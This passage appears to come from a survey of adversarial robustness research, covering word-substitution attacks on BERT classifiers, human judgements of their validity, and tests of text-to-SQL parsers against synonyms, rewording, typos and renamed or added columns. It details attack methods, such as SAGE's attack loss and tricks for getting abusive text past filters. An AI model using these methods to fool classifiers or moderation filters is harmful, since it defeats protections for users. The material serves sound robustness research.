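| Attack | Success on news | Success on Yelp | Rating, words alone | Rating, in context | Share above 5, in context |
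|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| Ren and colleagues | 65.0% | 92.2% | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Ren and colleagues' substitutions lost the most when the workers could see the context, and Chiang and Lee's count suggests why. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, but the attack pools all the senses of a word. For "I highly recommend it", the right sense offers "commend", while another sense offers "urge". Of 26,600 words that the attack replaced in news stories, Chiang and Lee classed only 20.2% of the replacements as synonyms in the right sense, and 75.4% as synonyms in a wrong one. (They used software to decide which sense a word had, and it can be wrong.)

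Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated how often every substitution in a successful attack would be acceptable:

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of substitutions that pass. If q is 0.24, an attack that changes one word is valid 24% of the time, one that changes two words 6%, and one that changes three about 1%. Weighting these rates by p(i) and adding them up gave about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. By this estimate, between 96% and 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve the meaning.

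That estimate depends on strong assumptions. The formula treats substitutions in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the attacks look better than they are, because readers are less likely to accept several changes together, but good substitutions could also cluster in the same texts, which would raise the true figure. The estimate also counts a whole text as a failure if it contains a single weak substitution. And it covers only the examples the attacks found, though an attack that stops as soon as the label changes may miss a better edit. Morris and colleagues' strict attack comes closer to showing how often an acceptable edit exists, and it succeeded on 5% to 15% of texts.

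### A defence from random near-synonyms

Hauser and colleagues also found that the words TextFooler replaced in the news stories had appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, and their replacements only 18 times. The original words were most typical of the correct topic in 67% of cases, compared with 25% for the replacements, so a classifier that only counted words would have changed its answer too.

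If the attacks work by supplying unfamiliar words, training on such words should help. During training, the defence uses gradients to choose up to 40% of the words in each text and replaces them with random words whose vectors have a similarity above 0.5 to the originals, favouring the less similar ones, as the attacks do. The model trains on both the original and the altered text. After training, when the model classifies a text, the defence makes eight copies, randomly replaces 40% of the words in each (excluding stop words), and adds up the model's scores.

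The training step alone cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on news and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp. With the eight copies, the rate fell to 3.9% on news and 4.4% on Yelp, and accuracy on ordinary texts dropped by less than one point. Training on the news data took five and a half hours, compared with 160 hours for a method that generated attacks during training.

The last figures are probably too favourable, because Hauser and colleagues attacked the model without the eight copies and then checked how many of the resulting texts the copies rescued. They acknowledge that an attacker could query the whole system instead. Mein and colleagues' experience with stored examples suggests that this could make a large difference.

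Hauser and colleagues made TextFooler compare each altered text with the original instead of the previous version. This simple correction also greatly reduced its success rate, to 25.0% on news and 49.2% on Yelp with no defence. They conclude that BERT is much more robust than the attack papers suggest, and that researchers would learn more from a 10–20% success rate with valid examples than from 80–90% with nonsensical words.

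### Does the label survive?

People who design attacks can reasonably reply that an edit to a film review only has to preserve whether the review is positive or negative. TextFooler changed "a mildly entertaining 77 minutes" to "a marginally comical 77 minutes". The meaning has shifted and the prose is worse, but the reviewer still seems to have quite liked the film, so a model that now labels the review negative has made a mistake. Similarly, someone trying to get abuse past a filter may only need the message to get through and remain abusive, even if it differs from the original, which nobody else will see.

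*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest study to measure separately whether altered text keeps its label and whether it keeps its meaning. Its 378 participants saw original reviews and reviews altered by nine attacks. They judged the sentiment, whether a computer had altered the text, and how well an altered version kept the original's meaning, from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"). The table gives five of the attacks.

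| Text | Readers gave the correct label | Readers suspected a computer | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% | |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster genetic attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| Ren and colleagues | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 2.11 |

Readers labelled TextFooler's altered texts almost as accurately as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. If an attack only has to preserve the label, most of TextFooler's successes on short reviews were real errors by the model, even though readers thought the meaning had only partly survived. BAE fails that standard, because readers did little better than guess when labelling its texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues' finding that readers would put 28% of altered texts in a different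 class should be compared with the 11% of untouched reviews that readers "mislabelled".

*TCAB* (2022) had five workers label each of 5,581 attacked texts for sentiment or abuse. Depending on the attack, 61.1% to 73.9% of the texts kept their original label. One edit changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", which reverses the sentiment. Some smaller studies report better results. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), four raters labelled altered texts correctly 82% and 94% of the time on two datasets, against 84% and 97% for the originals. In *PromptRobust* (2023), five volunteers found at least 85% of altered prompts acceptable. In both studies, the researchers were testing their own attacks with few judges, and Dyrmishi and colleagues found that earlier small studies were generally too optimistic.

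How much meaning an edit can lose depends on the task. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes attacks on misinformation classifiers that substitute words proposed by a language model. People checked a sample of the altered texts from a fact-checking dataset and found that 7% kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. One substitution can make a factual claim true or false, so in this task an edit that loses the meaning often makes the original label invalid too. For question answering, *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) uses a more direct check: annotators answer the question from the altered passage, and the researchers compare their answers with the known one.

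Suspicion matters only if somebody reads the text, and it also depends on the text's length. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, while *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) used research papers. Its annotators, who had experience of academic writing, tried to identify the papers an attack had altered, and for BERT-Attack they were right 50% of the time.

### Better edits are possible

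Good edits may be common even though the automatic ones are poor. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) asked crowdworkers to replace words until a sentiment classifier made a mistake, and they succeeded about half the time. A follow-up, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022), found that people chose more common words than the programs did, and words closer in meaning to the originals than most of the programs chose. People needed about 11 queries per IMDB review, while one of the automated attacks needed 140,000.

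Language models now make some of these edits. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), edits chosen by language models did much better with human judges than earlier attacks. In *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025), 244 people compared false stories with summaries of the events described, and the altered stories seemed as realistic as the unaltered ones. That is a looser test than Morris and colleagues', because two different stories can both fit one summary.

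### Why similar vectors don't mean the same thing

Most of the automatic checks rely on cosine similarity between vectors. A program learns these vectors from the contexts in which words appear, so words with similar contexts end up close together, including many pairs that are not synonyms. In *SimLex-999*, Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) distinguish similarity, as between "cup" and "mug", from association, as between "coffee" and "cup". They found that every model they tested captured association better than similarity. Even the standard test of the time did not separate the two, and its human raters gave "coffee" and "cup" 6.8 out of 10.

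Antonyms are an extreme case, because "expensive" and "inexpensive" fit the same sentences. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016), Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues list the nearest neighbours of "expensive" in a popular set of vectors. They include "pricey" and "costly", but also "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Counter-fitting, their remedy, moves the vectors to lower this cost:

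Σ max(0, cos(u, w)) over known antonyms + Σ (1 − cos(u, w)) over known synonyms + Σ max(0, d′ − d) over original neighbours

The first sum pushes antonyms apart until their vectors are at right angles, and the second pulls synonyms together. The third penalises departures from the original arrangement, where d and d′ are the distances between two neighbouring words before and after the change.

Similarity between counter-fitted vectors separates synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly. Chiang and Lee measured a score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score was only 0.63 for separating synonyms of the right sense from synonyms of the wrong sense. Counter-fitting also leaves merely associated words close together, so the nearest neighbours of "British" include "London" and "BBC". Among the 30 nearest neighbours of a word that TextFooler had replaced, Chiang and Lee counted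 on average 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. About 27 were neither synonyms, antonyms nor other forms of the word. WordNet's lists are incomplete, so some of those 27 may be usable, but Chiang and Lee describe most of them as unrelated.

Checking substitutions with a sentence encoder doesn't solve this problem. When Chiang and Lee replaced words with antonyms, the sentence's similarity to the original fell no faster than when they used synonyms. Even substituting random common words left the similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, and attacks often set their minimum at about 0.85 or lower. Changing one word has little effect on a vector that represents the whole sentence, even if the change reverses the sentence's meaning.

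Newer models have the same problem. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a sentence about funding gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original. The negated sentence scored higher, at 0.98. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found that cosine similarity hardly separates synonyms from antonyms inside GPT-2 or Llama 3.1. Llama's internal activations do contain the information, because a simple classifier trained on them recognised antonym pairs with up to 98% accuracy and synonym pairs with up to 74%. Confusing synonyms with antonyms does more damage in column names than in sentences.

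Alternatively, a language model can judge whether the meaning has survived. *perturber* (2026), a service that rewrites text for robustness tests, uses such a judge and also measures how much the wording changed, so that the judge gets no credit for approving near-identical text. The judge gave low marks to rewrites of JSON schemas, which describe the structure of data, because it treated a change of structure as a change of meaning. These marks come from only one or two inputs.

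## From 2020: rewording and misspelling the question put to a database

Questions to a text-to-SQL system are ordinary prose, so attacks designed for reviews and news stories can be used on them with little adaptation. An edited question is also easier to score than an edited schema, because the gold SQL stays the same as long as the question's meaning is unchanged.

That condition is stricter than requiring a review to stay favourable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, point out that even a slight change to a question's meaning changes the correct query, so a system that writes the new query has made no mistake. They therefore use an edited question as a test only if it means exactly the same as the original.

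### Writing a new question from the query

*Generating Semantically Valid Adversarial Questions for TableQA* (Zhu, Zhou and Xia, 2020) attacks SQLova, a BERT-based system that answers WikiSQL questions. SQLova receives the question and the table's column names, but none of the rows. Given a table of medals and the question "What is the bronze value associated with ranks over 5?", it should write SELECT Bronze WHERE Rank > 5.

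Their white-box attack, SAGE, writes a whole new question instead of editing the old one. It trains a network to turn the gold SQL into a question, using a loss with three terms:

L = L_question + 0.8 · L_meaning + 0.1 · L_attack

L_question is low when the new question resembles the benchmark's own question for that query. L_meaning is one minus a similarity score between the new question and the original. L_attack falls as SQLova gives less probability to the correct query. The gradient of L_attack cannot pass through discrete words, so SAGE uses a smooth approximation to the choice of each word during training. It also swaps the names and numbers in the query's conditions for placeholders, so that the new question keeps those names and numbers.

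Zhu and colleagues compared SAGE with HotFlip-style gradient attacks that change a single word, and with a version of their own generator trained without L_attack. Three native speakers judged 100 questions from each method.

| Attack | Wrong query | Wrong answer | Judged to ask the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one word with any word | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.3% |
| Replace one word with one of its ten nearest neighbours | 23.8% | 18.2% | 64.0% |
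| New question, no attempt to mislead | 7.8% | 6.1% | 90.3% |
| SAGE | 17.6% | 14.5% | 78.7% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that SAGE offers the best balance between causing errors and keeping the meaning. The judges also found its questions more fluent than those with single-word edits. But the case for SAGE as a source of valid errors is weaker than this suggests, because the judges rated a sample of all the questions, whether or not these had fooled SQLova. If errors were equally common among valid and invalid questions, the nearest-neighbour attack would cause valid errors on about 15% of items and SAGE on about 14%.

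In one example, SAGE reworded "What is the sum of wins after 1999?" as "How many wins have a year later than 1999?", and SQLova counted the rows instead of adding up the wins. Training a smaller SQLova on 56,000 SAGE questions cut the rate of wrong queries under SAGE from 16.6% to 10.3%, but under the nearest-neighbour attack only from 27.4% to 25.3%. As with distracting sentences and typos, training helped most against the kind of edit used in training.

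### Changing a word or changing the sentence

Huang and colleagues tested three semantic parsers, programs that turn a sentence into a formal expression a computer can evaluate. Text-to-SQL is semantic parsing where that expression is SQL. These parsers instead produced logical forms, for small sets of questions about geography, flights and job listings.

They edited each question in six ways. Three inserted, deleted or replaced a function word such as "in" or "the", and a fourth replaced another word with one that a language model proposed. The other two changed the whole sentence. Back-translation turned "what state is the largest in population" into "state with the largest population", and reordering turned it into "the largest population is in what state". Crowdworkers checked the three kinds of edit most likely to change the meaning, and approved 83% of the language model's replacements,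 82% of the back-translations and 61% of the reorderings. Only approved questions went into the test.

The table shows the accuracy of Coarse2Fine, the strongest parser on the geography and flight questions, before and after each edit. The accuracy before editing differs between rows because each row covers only the questions that had a valid edit of that kind.

| Edit | Jobs | Geography | Flights |
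|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a function word | 84.4 → 77.8 | 87.6 → 85.2 | 84.2 → 82.7 |
| Delete a function word | 84.2 → 81.5 | 85.7 → 72.6 | 83.1 → 73.2 |
| Replace function words | 84.2 → 71.6 | 87.0 → 82.3 | 86.1 → 68.2 |
| Replace another word | 79.1 → 76.9 | 87.4 → 70.9 | 85.6 → 68.9 |
| Back-translation | 84.4 → 46.1 | 86.9 → 56.3 | 86.6 → 63.3 |
| Reordering | 84.9 → 48.8 | 90.8 → 48.9 | 87.0 → 52.1 |

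Sentence edits hurt performance far more than word edits, and the other two parsers showed the same pattern. Reordering keeps the original words, so the parsers must have depended heavily on the word order of their training questions.

Some of the test items are doubtful, though. One reordered question that fooled all three parsers reads "in s0, the lowest point in mississippi", which few people would type. Another edit only doubled the word "from" in a request for "the nonstop flight and fare" between two cities, and all three parsers then added a condition about the fare. The gold answer has no such condition, but the question does mention the fare, so this is not clearly an error.

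Adding edited copies of a fifth of the training questions made the parsers more robust, even though nobody had checked that the copies kept the original meaning. Accuracy on ordinary questions did not change significantly. Training on small shifts to the word vectors hardly helped, except on the job listings.

### Matching names by spelling

When Huang and colleagues changed "major" to "main" in a question about the rivers of Ohio, all three parsers left out the condition that the river be major. That condition is named "major" in the logical form, a word that appeared in the original question but not in the edited one.

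*Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution* (Gan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the people who wrote the Spider questions often used the names of the tables and columns. The leading text-to-SQL models of the time relied on this for schema linking. They searched for words that appeared in both the question and the schema, and gave the matches to the neural network as hints. Someone who has never seen the schema would often use different words.

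Gan and colleagues built a test set, Spider-Syn, to measure the effect. Four computer science students took Spider questions and substituted synonyms for words that referred to tables, columns or, in a few cases, stored values. They mostly used common words and did not pick synonyms to fool a model. They altered 5,672 of the 8,034 training and development questions, with about one change per question, and left the gold SQL and the schemas unchanged. The students then reviewed each other's work, and native English speakers reviewed it again.

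The choice of synonym depended on the database. "Country" can usually replace "nationality", but the students did not use it in a database where "country" meant the country of birth. A "flight number" could become a "flight code", although "code" is not a general synonym for "number". They kept "id", "age", "name" and "year" because these are the standard words for what they describe. A substitute could differ slightly in meaning from the original, as long as the gold SQL still fitted. In one question "dog" became "puppy", and the query still had to look for "dog" because the database had no separate entry for puppies.

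Gan and colleagues trained four models on the original Spider questions and measured exact match on 1,034 development questions in each version.

| Model | Spider | Spider-Syn |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5% | 23.6% |
| IRNet | 53.2% | 28.4% |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7% | 33.6% |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% |

RAT-SQL was then the best open-source model on Spider. Using BERT reduced the drop in its score, presumably because BERT had learned from ordinary text that some differently spelled words are related, but the model still lost more than 20 points.

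The errors were mostly in the parts of the query that name tables and columns. For RAT-SQL with BERT, the F1 score for the SELECT clause fell from 0.910 to 0.699, and the score for GROUP BY, which names the columns used to group rows, fell from 0.816 to 0.553. The score for choosing the right SQL keywords fell only from 0.897 to 0.876, so the model usually still worked out what kind of query to write.

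Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020) had found the same weakness in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*. They counted the questions that explicitly mention every column whose values the query tests. The share was 39.2% in Spider's development set and ranged from zero to 11.4% in eight older datasets. They then picked 508 development questions whose queries compare a column with a value or use a column in a clause such as ORDER BY. They edited these by hand to remove or reword the column names, except for those of the columns to return. For example, they cut "by age" from "ordered by age from the oldest to the youngest", and changed the stadium "with the highest capacity" to the one "that can accommodate the most people". In the resulting set, called Spider-Realistic, 1.8% of questions mention every tested column.

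With access only to the schema, RAT-SQL with BERT wrote queries that returned the right results for 52.4% of the Spider-Realistic questions, compared with 69.8% of the full development set. The gap is larger than the effect of the edits, because the 508 questions were deliberately chosen to be complex and the model would probably have scored below 69.8% on their original wording too. When the model could also match words in the question to values stored in the database, it scored 62.1% on Spider-Realistic. A value can identify a column that the question never names. For example, "France" might identify a column of countries.

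One error shows the role of spelling. To list the names of tournaments with more than ten matches, the model needed the column tourney_name, but it returned the first names of players instead.

Deng and colleagues tried to teach models to link words to columns in general. They trained BERT on about 120,000 Wikipedia sentences, each paired with a table it describes, to predict which columns a sentence mentions, which of its words are table values, and which column each value belongs to. When the model saw only the schema, this training raised accuracy by 7.9 points on Spider-Realistic, to 60.3%, and by 4.4 points on the original Spider questions. The larger gain on Spider-Realistic fits the idea that the original questions let a model succeed by matching spellings.

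### Giving each column several names

Gan and colleagues also tested a defence that needs no retraining. The database's owner, or a program, lists several names for each table and column. For a table called "country", the list might include "nation" and "state". If a question contains one of the listed names, the system substitutes that name for the original in the schema that the model reads, and otherwise it keeps the original. When a question mentions "nation", the model therefore sees a table called "nation" and can match the spellings again.

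The table gives exact match for RAT-SQL with BERT under this defence and several kinds of extra training. For the tests in the two right-hand columns, a program replaced the schema words in the questions, using either the nearest word vectors or an adapted version of BERT-Attack.

| Method | Spider | Spider-Syn | Nearest vectors | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 69.7% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 48.8% |
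| Several names, chosen by hand | 67.4% | 62.6% | 34.2% | 44.5% |
| Several names, from word vectors | 68.7% | 56.0% | 61.2% | 52.5% |
| Training on Spider-Syn | 67.8% | 59.9% | 49.6% | 54.9% |
| Adversarial training, BERT-Attack | 68.7% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| Adversarial training, nearest vectors | 48.7% | 27.7% | 29.7% | 33.8% |

The hand-chosen names gave the best result on Spider-Syn, 62.6%, but they were the same synonyms that the students had put into the questions. Gan and colleagues describe this as an ideal case. Against synonyms from other sources, the hand-made list left the model slightly worse off than no defence at all. The automatic list has the same advantage in the nearest-vectors column, where the attack and the defence drew on the same vectors. Its 56.0% on Spider-Syn is the better guide to what an owner could expect when users choose their own words. (The several-names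 defence later failed when researchers edited the tables instead of the questions.)

Even so, the defence supports the spelling explanation. It recovered two-thirds of the accuracy lost to the synonyms just by restoring the match between the question and the schema, without teaching the model anything about meaning.

Adversarial training with nearest vectors was harmful because many of the substitutes were bad. In one question about which courses are taught on certain days, "courses" became "trajectory" and "days" became "jour". Gan and colleagues think such examples trained the model inconsistently on whether the most similar column was the right one. They got better substitutes from BERT-Attack by giving BERT other questions about the same database along with the one to edit. Without those extra questions, BERT treated "head" as a body part in a question about the head of a department.

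### Language models and generated paraphrases

*Solid-SQL* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports that leading systems based on large language models still performed poorly on Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic. Its remedy also targets schema linking. A language model rewords the training questions, for instance by changing "singer" to "musician", and a second model learns from both versions to pick the relevant tables and columns. The prompt for the model that writes the SQL then contains the whole schema, with an instruction to focus on those tables and columns. Many systems include only the selected part, so the model cannot recover a necessary column that the selection missed.

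Other rewordings can keep the column names in the question. In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) tried to measure the effect of wording separately from schema linking. Like SAGE, their method starts from the gold SQL. They give a language model the query and the schema and ask for ten different questions that the query would answer. Because the model sees the schema, the new questions tend to use its terms. They applied this to 1,000 Spider questions and compared execution accuracy on the originals and the 10,000 rewordings.

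| Model | Original questions | Rewordings | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 79.5% | 69.2% | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 77.1% | 66.9% | 10.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 62.9% | 42.5% | 20.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 65.2% | 12.2 |

The smallest Llama model lost the most, and Safarzadeh and colleagues attribute this to its limited ability to handle new wording. But each model answered questions it had written itself. A weak model may write worse questions as well as worse SQL, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed to the loss.

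The check on meaning was also lenient. Safarzadeh and colleagues compared each rewording with the original using sentence vectors and, based on expert review, took a similarity above 0.6 as a sign that the meaning had survived. More than 98% of the rewordings passed. In other tests, such similarity scores barely change when a sentence's meaning is reversed, and they may miss a lost detail too. One original question requests "the continent id, continent name, and the number of countries" for each continent. Its rewording asks "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" This keeps the topic but doesn't ask for the id. A query without that column gives a different result from the gold SQL and may count as wrong.

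Missing details of this kind may explain part of the loss. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy fell by 27.9 points on queries with ORDER BY, but by only 5.2 points on the rest. On BIRD, whose questions and schemas are more complex, the same model lost much less. On questions that need no joins, it scored 59.5% with the original wording and 59.7% with the rewordings. On questions that need two joins, it scored 43.4% with the original wording and 45.2% with the rewordings.

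Safarzadeh and colleagues also asked how often at least one of several attempts succeeds. If c of n attempts at a question are correct, the chance that a random choice of k attempts includes a correct one is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three correct attempts out of ten, Pass@1 is 30% and Pass@5 is about 92%. They averaged this over the Spider questions for a small GPT-4o model. When the model answered the same original question ten times, Pass@1 was 76.0% and Pass@10 was 81.3%. When it answered ten rewordings once each, the figures were 67.1% and 84.6%. So for most queries some wording led to the right SQL, but an average wording did worse than the original. Dave and colleagues note that several attempts are no practical substitute for getting a single attempt right in a system that people use, since the system would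 also need to know which attempt was correct.

### Typing errors, rewording and agents

The most recent of these tests, in *LLM NL2SQL Robustness* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1, which were among the strongest models available in early 2026. Each model did two kinds of task. In the single-pass task, it received a Spider question without worked examples and had to write the SQL in one attempt. In the agent task, it could send commands to the database over several turns, look at the results, and decide when to give its final answer.

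Tu and colleagues edited the questions with simple programs and with GPT-5.2. Some edits imitated typing errors by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, swapping adjacent letters, adding or removing spaces, or capitalising letters at random. Others put the question into the past or future tense, changed word endings, translated the question into Chinese, or translated it into Chinese and back.

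The models handled several of these edits well, but typing errors and rewording both caused notable losses. Typing errors did more harm in the single pass, and rewording did more harm to the agents. This may be because an agent can look up names and values in the database, which might be enough to resolve a misspelling but helps less when rewording has made the question unclear.

The comparison is weak evidence about agents, however, because the two tasks used different questions. The single pass used 200 questions from Spider, while the agents answered 135 from Spider 2.0-lite, part of a newer and harder benchmark based on the databases of real businesses. Rewording may lower scores more on harder questions. The samples are also small, and a score of 50% on 135 questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

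Translating the questions into Chinese and back may also have slightly changed what some of them asked for, because GPT-5.2 was instructed to capture "the literal meaning of the Chinese phrasing" and to list any nuances lost or gained.

Tu and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, as an agent, and it answered only about 12% to 15% of the questions correctly. If a model fails most of the original questions, its accuracy cannot fall much, so a small drop would not be evidence that it is robust.

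In another test, Tu and colleagues kept the question unchanged and added one, two or five irrelevant databases to the agent's environment, chosen either at random or for having the most similar names. For a database called E_commerce, the closest matches included Brazilian_E_Commerce and electronic_sales. The agent first had to find the right database, much as the question answering models of 2017 had to find the right sentence in a paragraph with a distractor. In their summary, they name typing errors and rewording, but not the extra databases, as causes of notable losses.

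## 2022: renaming and adding columns

Database maintainers change the tables while users keep asking the same questions. Ma and Wang (2020) argued in *MT-Teql* that tests of text-to-SQL systems, often called parsers, should vary both the question and the schema, because the systems read them together. Existing benchmarks varied the schemas very little. Spider's training and development sets, for example, contain 9,693 questions but only 166 schemas.

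MT-Teql uses metamorphic testing, a software-testing method that can find errors without knowing the right answers. For example, sin(x) always equals sin(π − x), so a program that computes sines has a bug if it gives different results for x and π − x. MT-Teql gives a parser a question and a schema, then an edited version that should lead to the same query. It counts an error if the two queries differ, so nobody has to write gold SQL for the edited version.

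### Columns the query does not use

Four of MT-Teql's twelve edits change the question and eight change the schema. The schema edits include shuffling columns, deleting a key declaration, and splitting or merging tables. Three others rename, remove or insert a column, but only where the query doesn't use that column. In one example, "country" becomes "location". To insert a column, the program looks up the table's subject in a knowledge graph, a database of relations between things. Cars have engines, so a table of cars gets a column called ENGINE_ID. The same lookup could give a table of people a column called "head", so the program uses only relations with a high weight in the graph.

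In the published version of *MT-Teql*, Ma and Wang (2022) tested nine parsers. Renaming a column and inserting one each changed the query they produced in 1.2% of cases on average. Replacing a question word that signals a calculation, such as changing "number" to "amount", changed the query in 21.1% of cases.

The low error rates for schema edits result partly from the design. A parser should ignore columns the query doesn't use anyway, and the inserted columns relate to the table's subject, not to the column the question is about. A parser that writes the same wrong query twice also counts as consistent. SyntaxSQLNet, the weakest of the nine parsers, got only 22.4% of the original Spider questions right, yet its error rate of 3.2% in these tests was about average.

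### Two edits to the student table

Pi and colleagues edited the columns the query uses. They either renamed a column (REPLACE) or put a related column next to it (ADD), and left the question unchanged.

In the student table, renaming changes "Citizenship" to "Nationality". The question still asks for the names and citizenships of the three top-scoring students, so the correct query now has to select Nationality. The parser in their example writes this instead:

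```sql
SELECT "Student Name"
FROM Student
ORDER BY Score DESC
LIMIT 3
```

It finds the right three students but leaves out their countries.

For the other edit, they add "Instructor Name" because of "Student Name", and "Grade" because of "Score". This is the edited table with the highest scores first. It leaves out Citizenship and Semester, which stay the same:

| Student Name | Score | Grade | Instructor Name |
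|---|---|---|---|
| C | 97 | 5 | F |
| A | 92 | 6 | D |
| B | 90 | 6 | E |
| A | 89 | 6 | E |
| B | 85 | 5 | D |

The original query is still correct, but the parser writes:

```sql
SELECT "Student Name", "Instructor Name", Citizenship
FROM Student
ORDER BY Grade DESC
LIMIT 3
```

This returns the three rows with a grade of 6 (A twice and B once) along with their instructors, but omits C, who has the highest score. The result looks reasonable, so a user who doesn't read SQL might not notice the error. The missing column in the renamed case is much easier to spot.

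### When is a schema edit valid?

Pi and colleagues set two general requirements. People who know SQL must be able to write the correct query both before and after the edit, and the edited table must look natural. Both requirements depend on the table's context, which includes its caption, other columns and values. It also includes the domain (here, education) and the primary entity, the kind of thing the table describes (here, a student), both of which people infer for themselves.

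A new name for an existing column must have the same meaning as the old one in that context, be grammatical, suit the primary entity and sound natural to a native speaker. "Altitude" is a kind of height, but it can't replace "height" in a table about students. "Racer-up" can't replace "runner-up", even though "racer" and "runner" mean much the same thing. "Tallness" is accepted for a student's height, which seems lenient. The gold SQL has to use the new name.

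An added column must fit the table's domain, have a natural-sounding name, and be closely associated with an existing column, as an editor is with an author. It must not be usable in place of any existing column, because the question would then have two correct queries and the benchmark would mark one of them wrong. An added column that meets this condition leaves the gold SQL unchanged.

"Grade" in the student table comes close to breaking the last rule. In many schools a grade is a mark, so the column could be confused with Score. The values suggest that it means the year of school, because C has the highest score and a grade of only 5. A parser that reads only the column names cannot tell which meaning is intended. Still, the question says "scores" and the table has a column called Score, so a careful reader would choose correctly.

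In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) add rules that come from how databases work. A new name must not clash with an existing one, in the same table or in another. When a column's name changes, every foreign key and query that refers to it has to change too. In one of their examples, a hospital database has a Patient table with a column called ID, and a Laboratory table that refers to that column. The question asks for the ID, sex and diagnosis of patients with a low albumin level. Renaming ID to Patient_ID in both tables changes the gold SQL in three places, once in the list of columns to return and twice in the condition that joins the tables.

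It is easy to miss a foreign key when changing a schema. In Zhang and colleagues' own drawing of the example, the foreign key in the Laboratory table still refers to Patient(ID), a column that no longer exists.

### How annotators built ADVETA

Pi and colleagues used these principles to build ADVETA, a benchmark of edited tables from the development sets of Spider, WikiSQL and WTQ (a set of questions about Wikipedia tables). They renamed columns in one version of each set and added columns in another, which gives six subsets.

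Five annotators edited the tables in batches. For each batch, one annotator made the edits, another reviewed them, and the two settled any disagreements. They edited only columns that at least one question mentions. To rename columns, they thought of new names themselves and could use Google. To add columns, they chose three to five from a list of 20 that a program had retrieved from 600,000 web tables.

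Spider's 81 development tables have an average of 5.45 columns. The annotators found about three new names for each of an average of 2.62 columns per table. The new names raised the average number of names for each distinct meaning from 1.35 to 6.33.

Many of the new names differ from the old ones by more than one word. "Cell number" becomes "Tel.", "Air date" becomes "Release time" and "Written by" becomes "Author". The columns added for "Citizenship" include "Home address" and "Passport type", and those added for "Population" include "Households" and "Density".

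Some of the published samples break the rules. One new name for a film's "Directed by" is "Conductor", which is a different job. One for "Date of birth" is "Born time", which few native speakers would use. Pi and colleagues don't report how often people write the right query for the edited tables, although that was their first requirement. Jia and Liang had measured human accuracy on their edited paragraphs in 2017. Without such a figure, it is hard to say how much of a parser's drop in accuracy comes from bad names.

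The added columns are also empty. Exact-match scoring never runs the query, so the benchmark didn't need any values. But real columns have values, which often show what the column means, as they do for "Grade".

### One table, many questions

Pi and colleagues argue that editing tables is more efficient than editing questions, because an edited table affects every question about it, while a reworded question tests a parser on only one item. They also think understanding a table takes annotators less effort than understanding questions.

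The paper's figures support this. Annotating 3,124 tables took 253 hours, paid at 10 dollars an hour, or just under five minutes per table for both kinds of edit. The Spider tables are used for 1,034 development questions. CoSQL and SParC, two sets of conversations in which a user asks several questions in a row, add another 2,924 questions on the same tables, for a total of about 49 per table. WikiSQL has only about three per table, with 8,421 questions and 2,716 tables. Across all five datasets, the annotation took about one minute per question.

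The gain from renaming is smaller than this suggests, because a new name mainly affects questions whose queries use that column. Ma and Wang's parsers hardly reacted to a new name on other questions. A single bad name, such as "Conductor", can also spoil every question about a film's director.

### What the edits did to parsers

Pi and colleagues trained each parser on its original training set, then tested it on the original and edited tables. For each question, they edited every column in the gold SQL, choosing at random from the names the annotators had supplied. They did this five times with new random choices and averaged the results, which varied by at most 2.3 points either way. The table gives exact-match scores.

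| Data | Parser | Original tables | Renamed columns | Added columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | DuoRAT | 69.9% | 23.8% | 36.4% |
| Spider | ETA | 70.8% | 27.6% | 39.9% |
| WikiSQL | SQLova | 81.6% | 27.2% | 66.2% |
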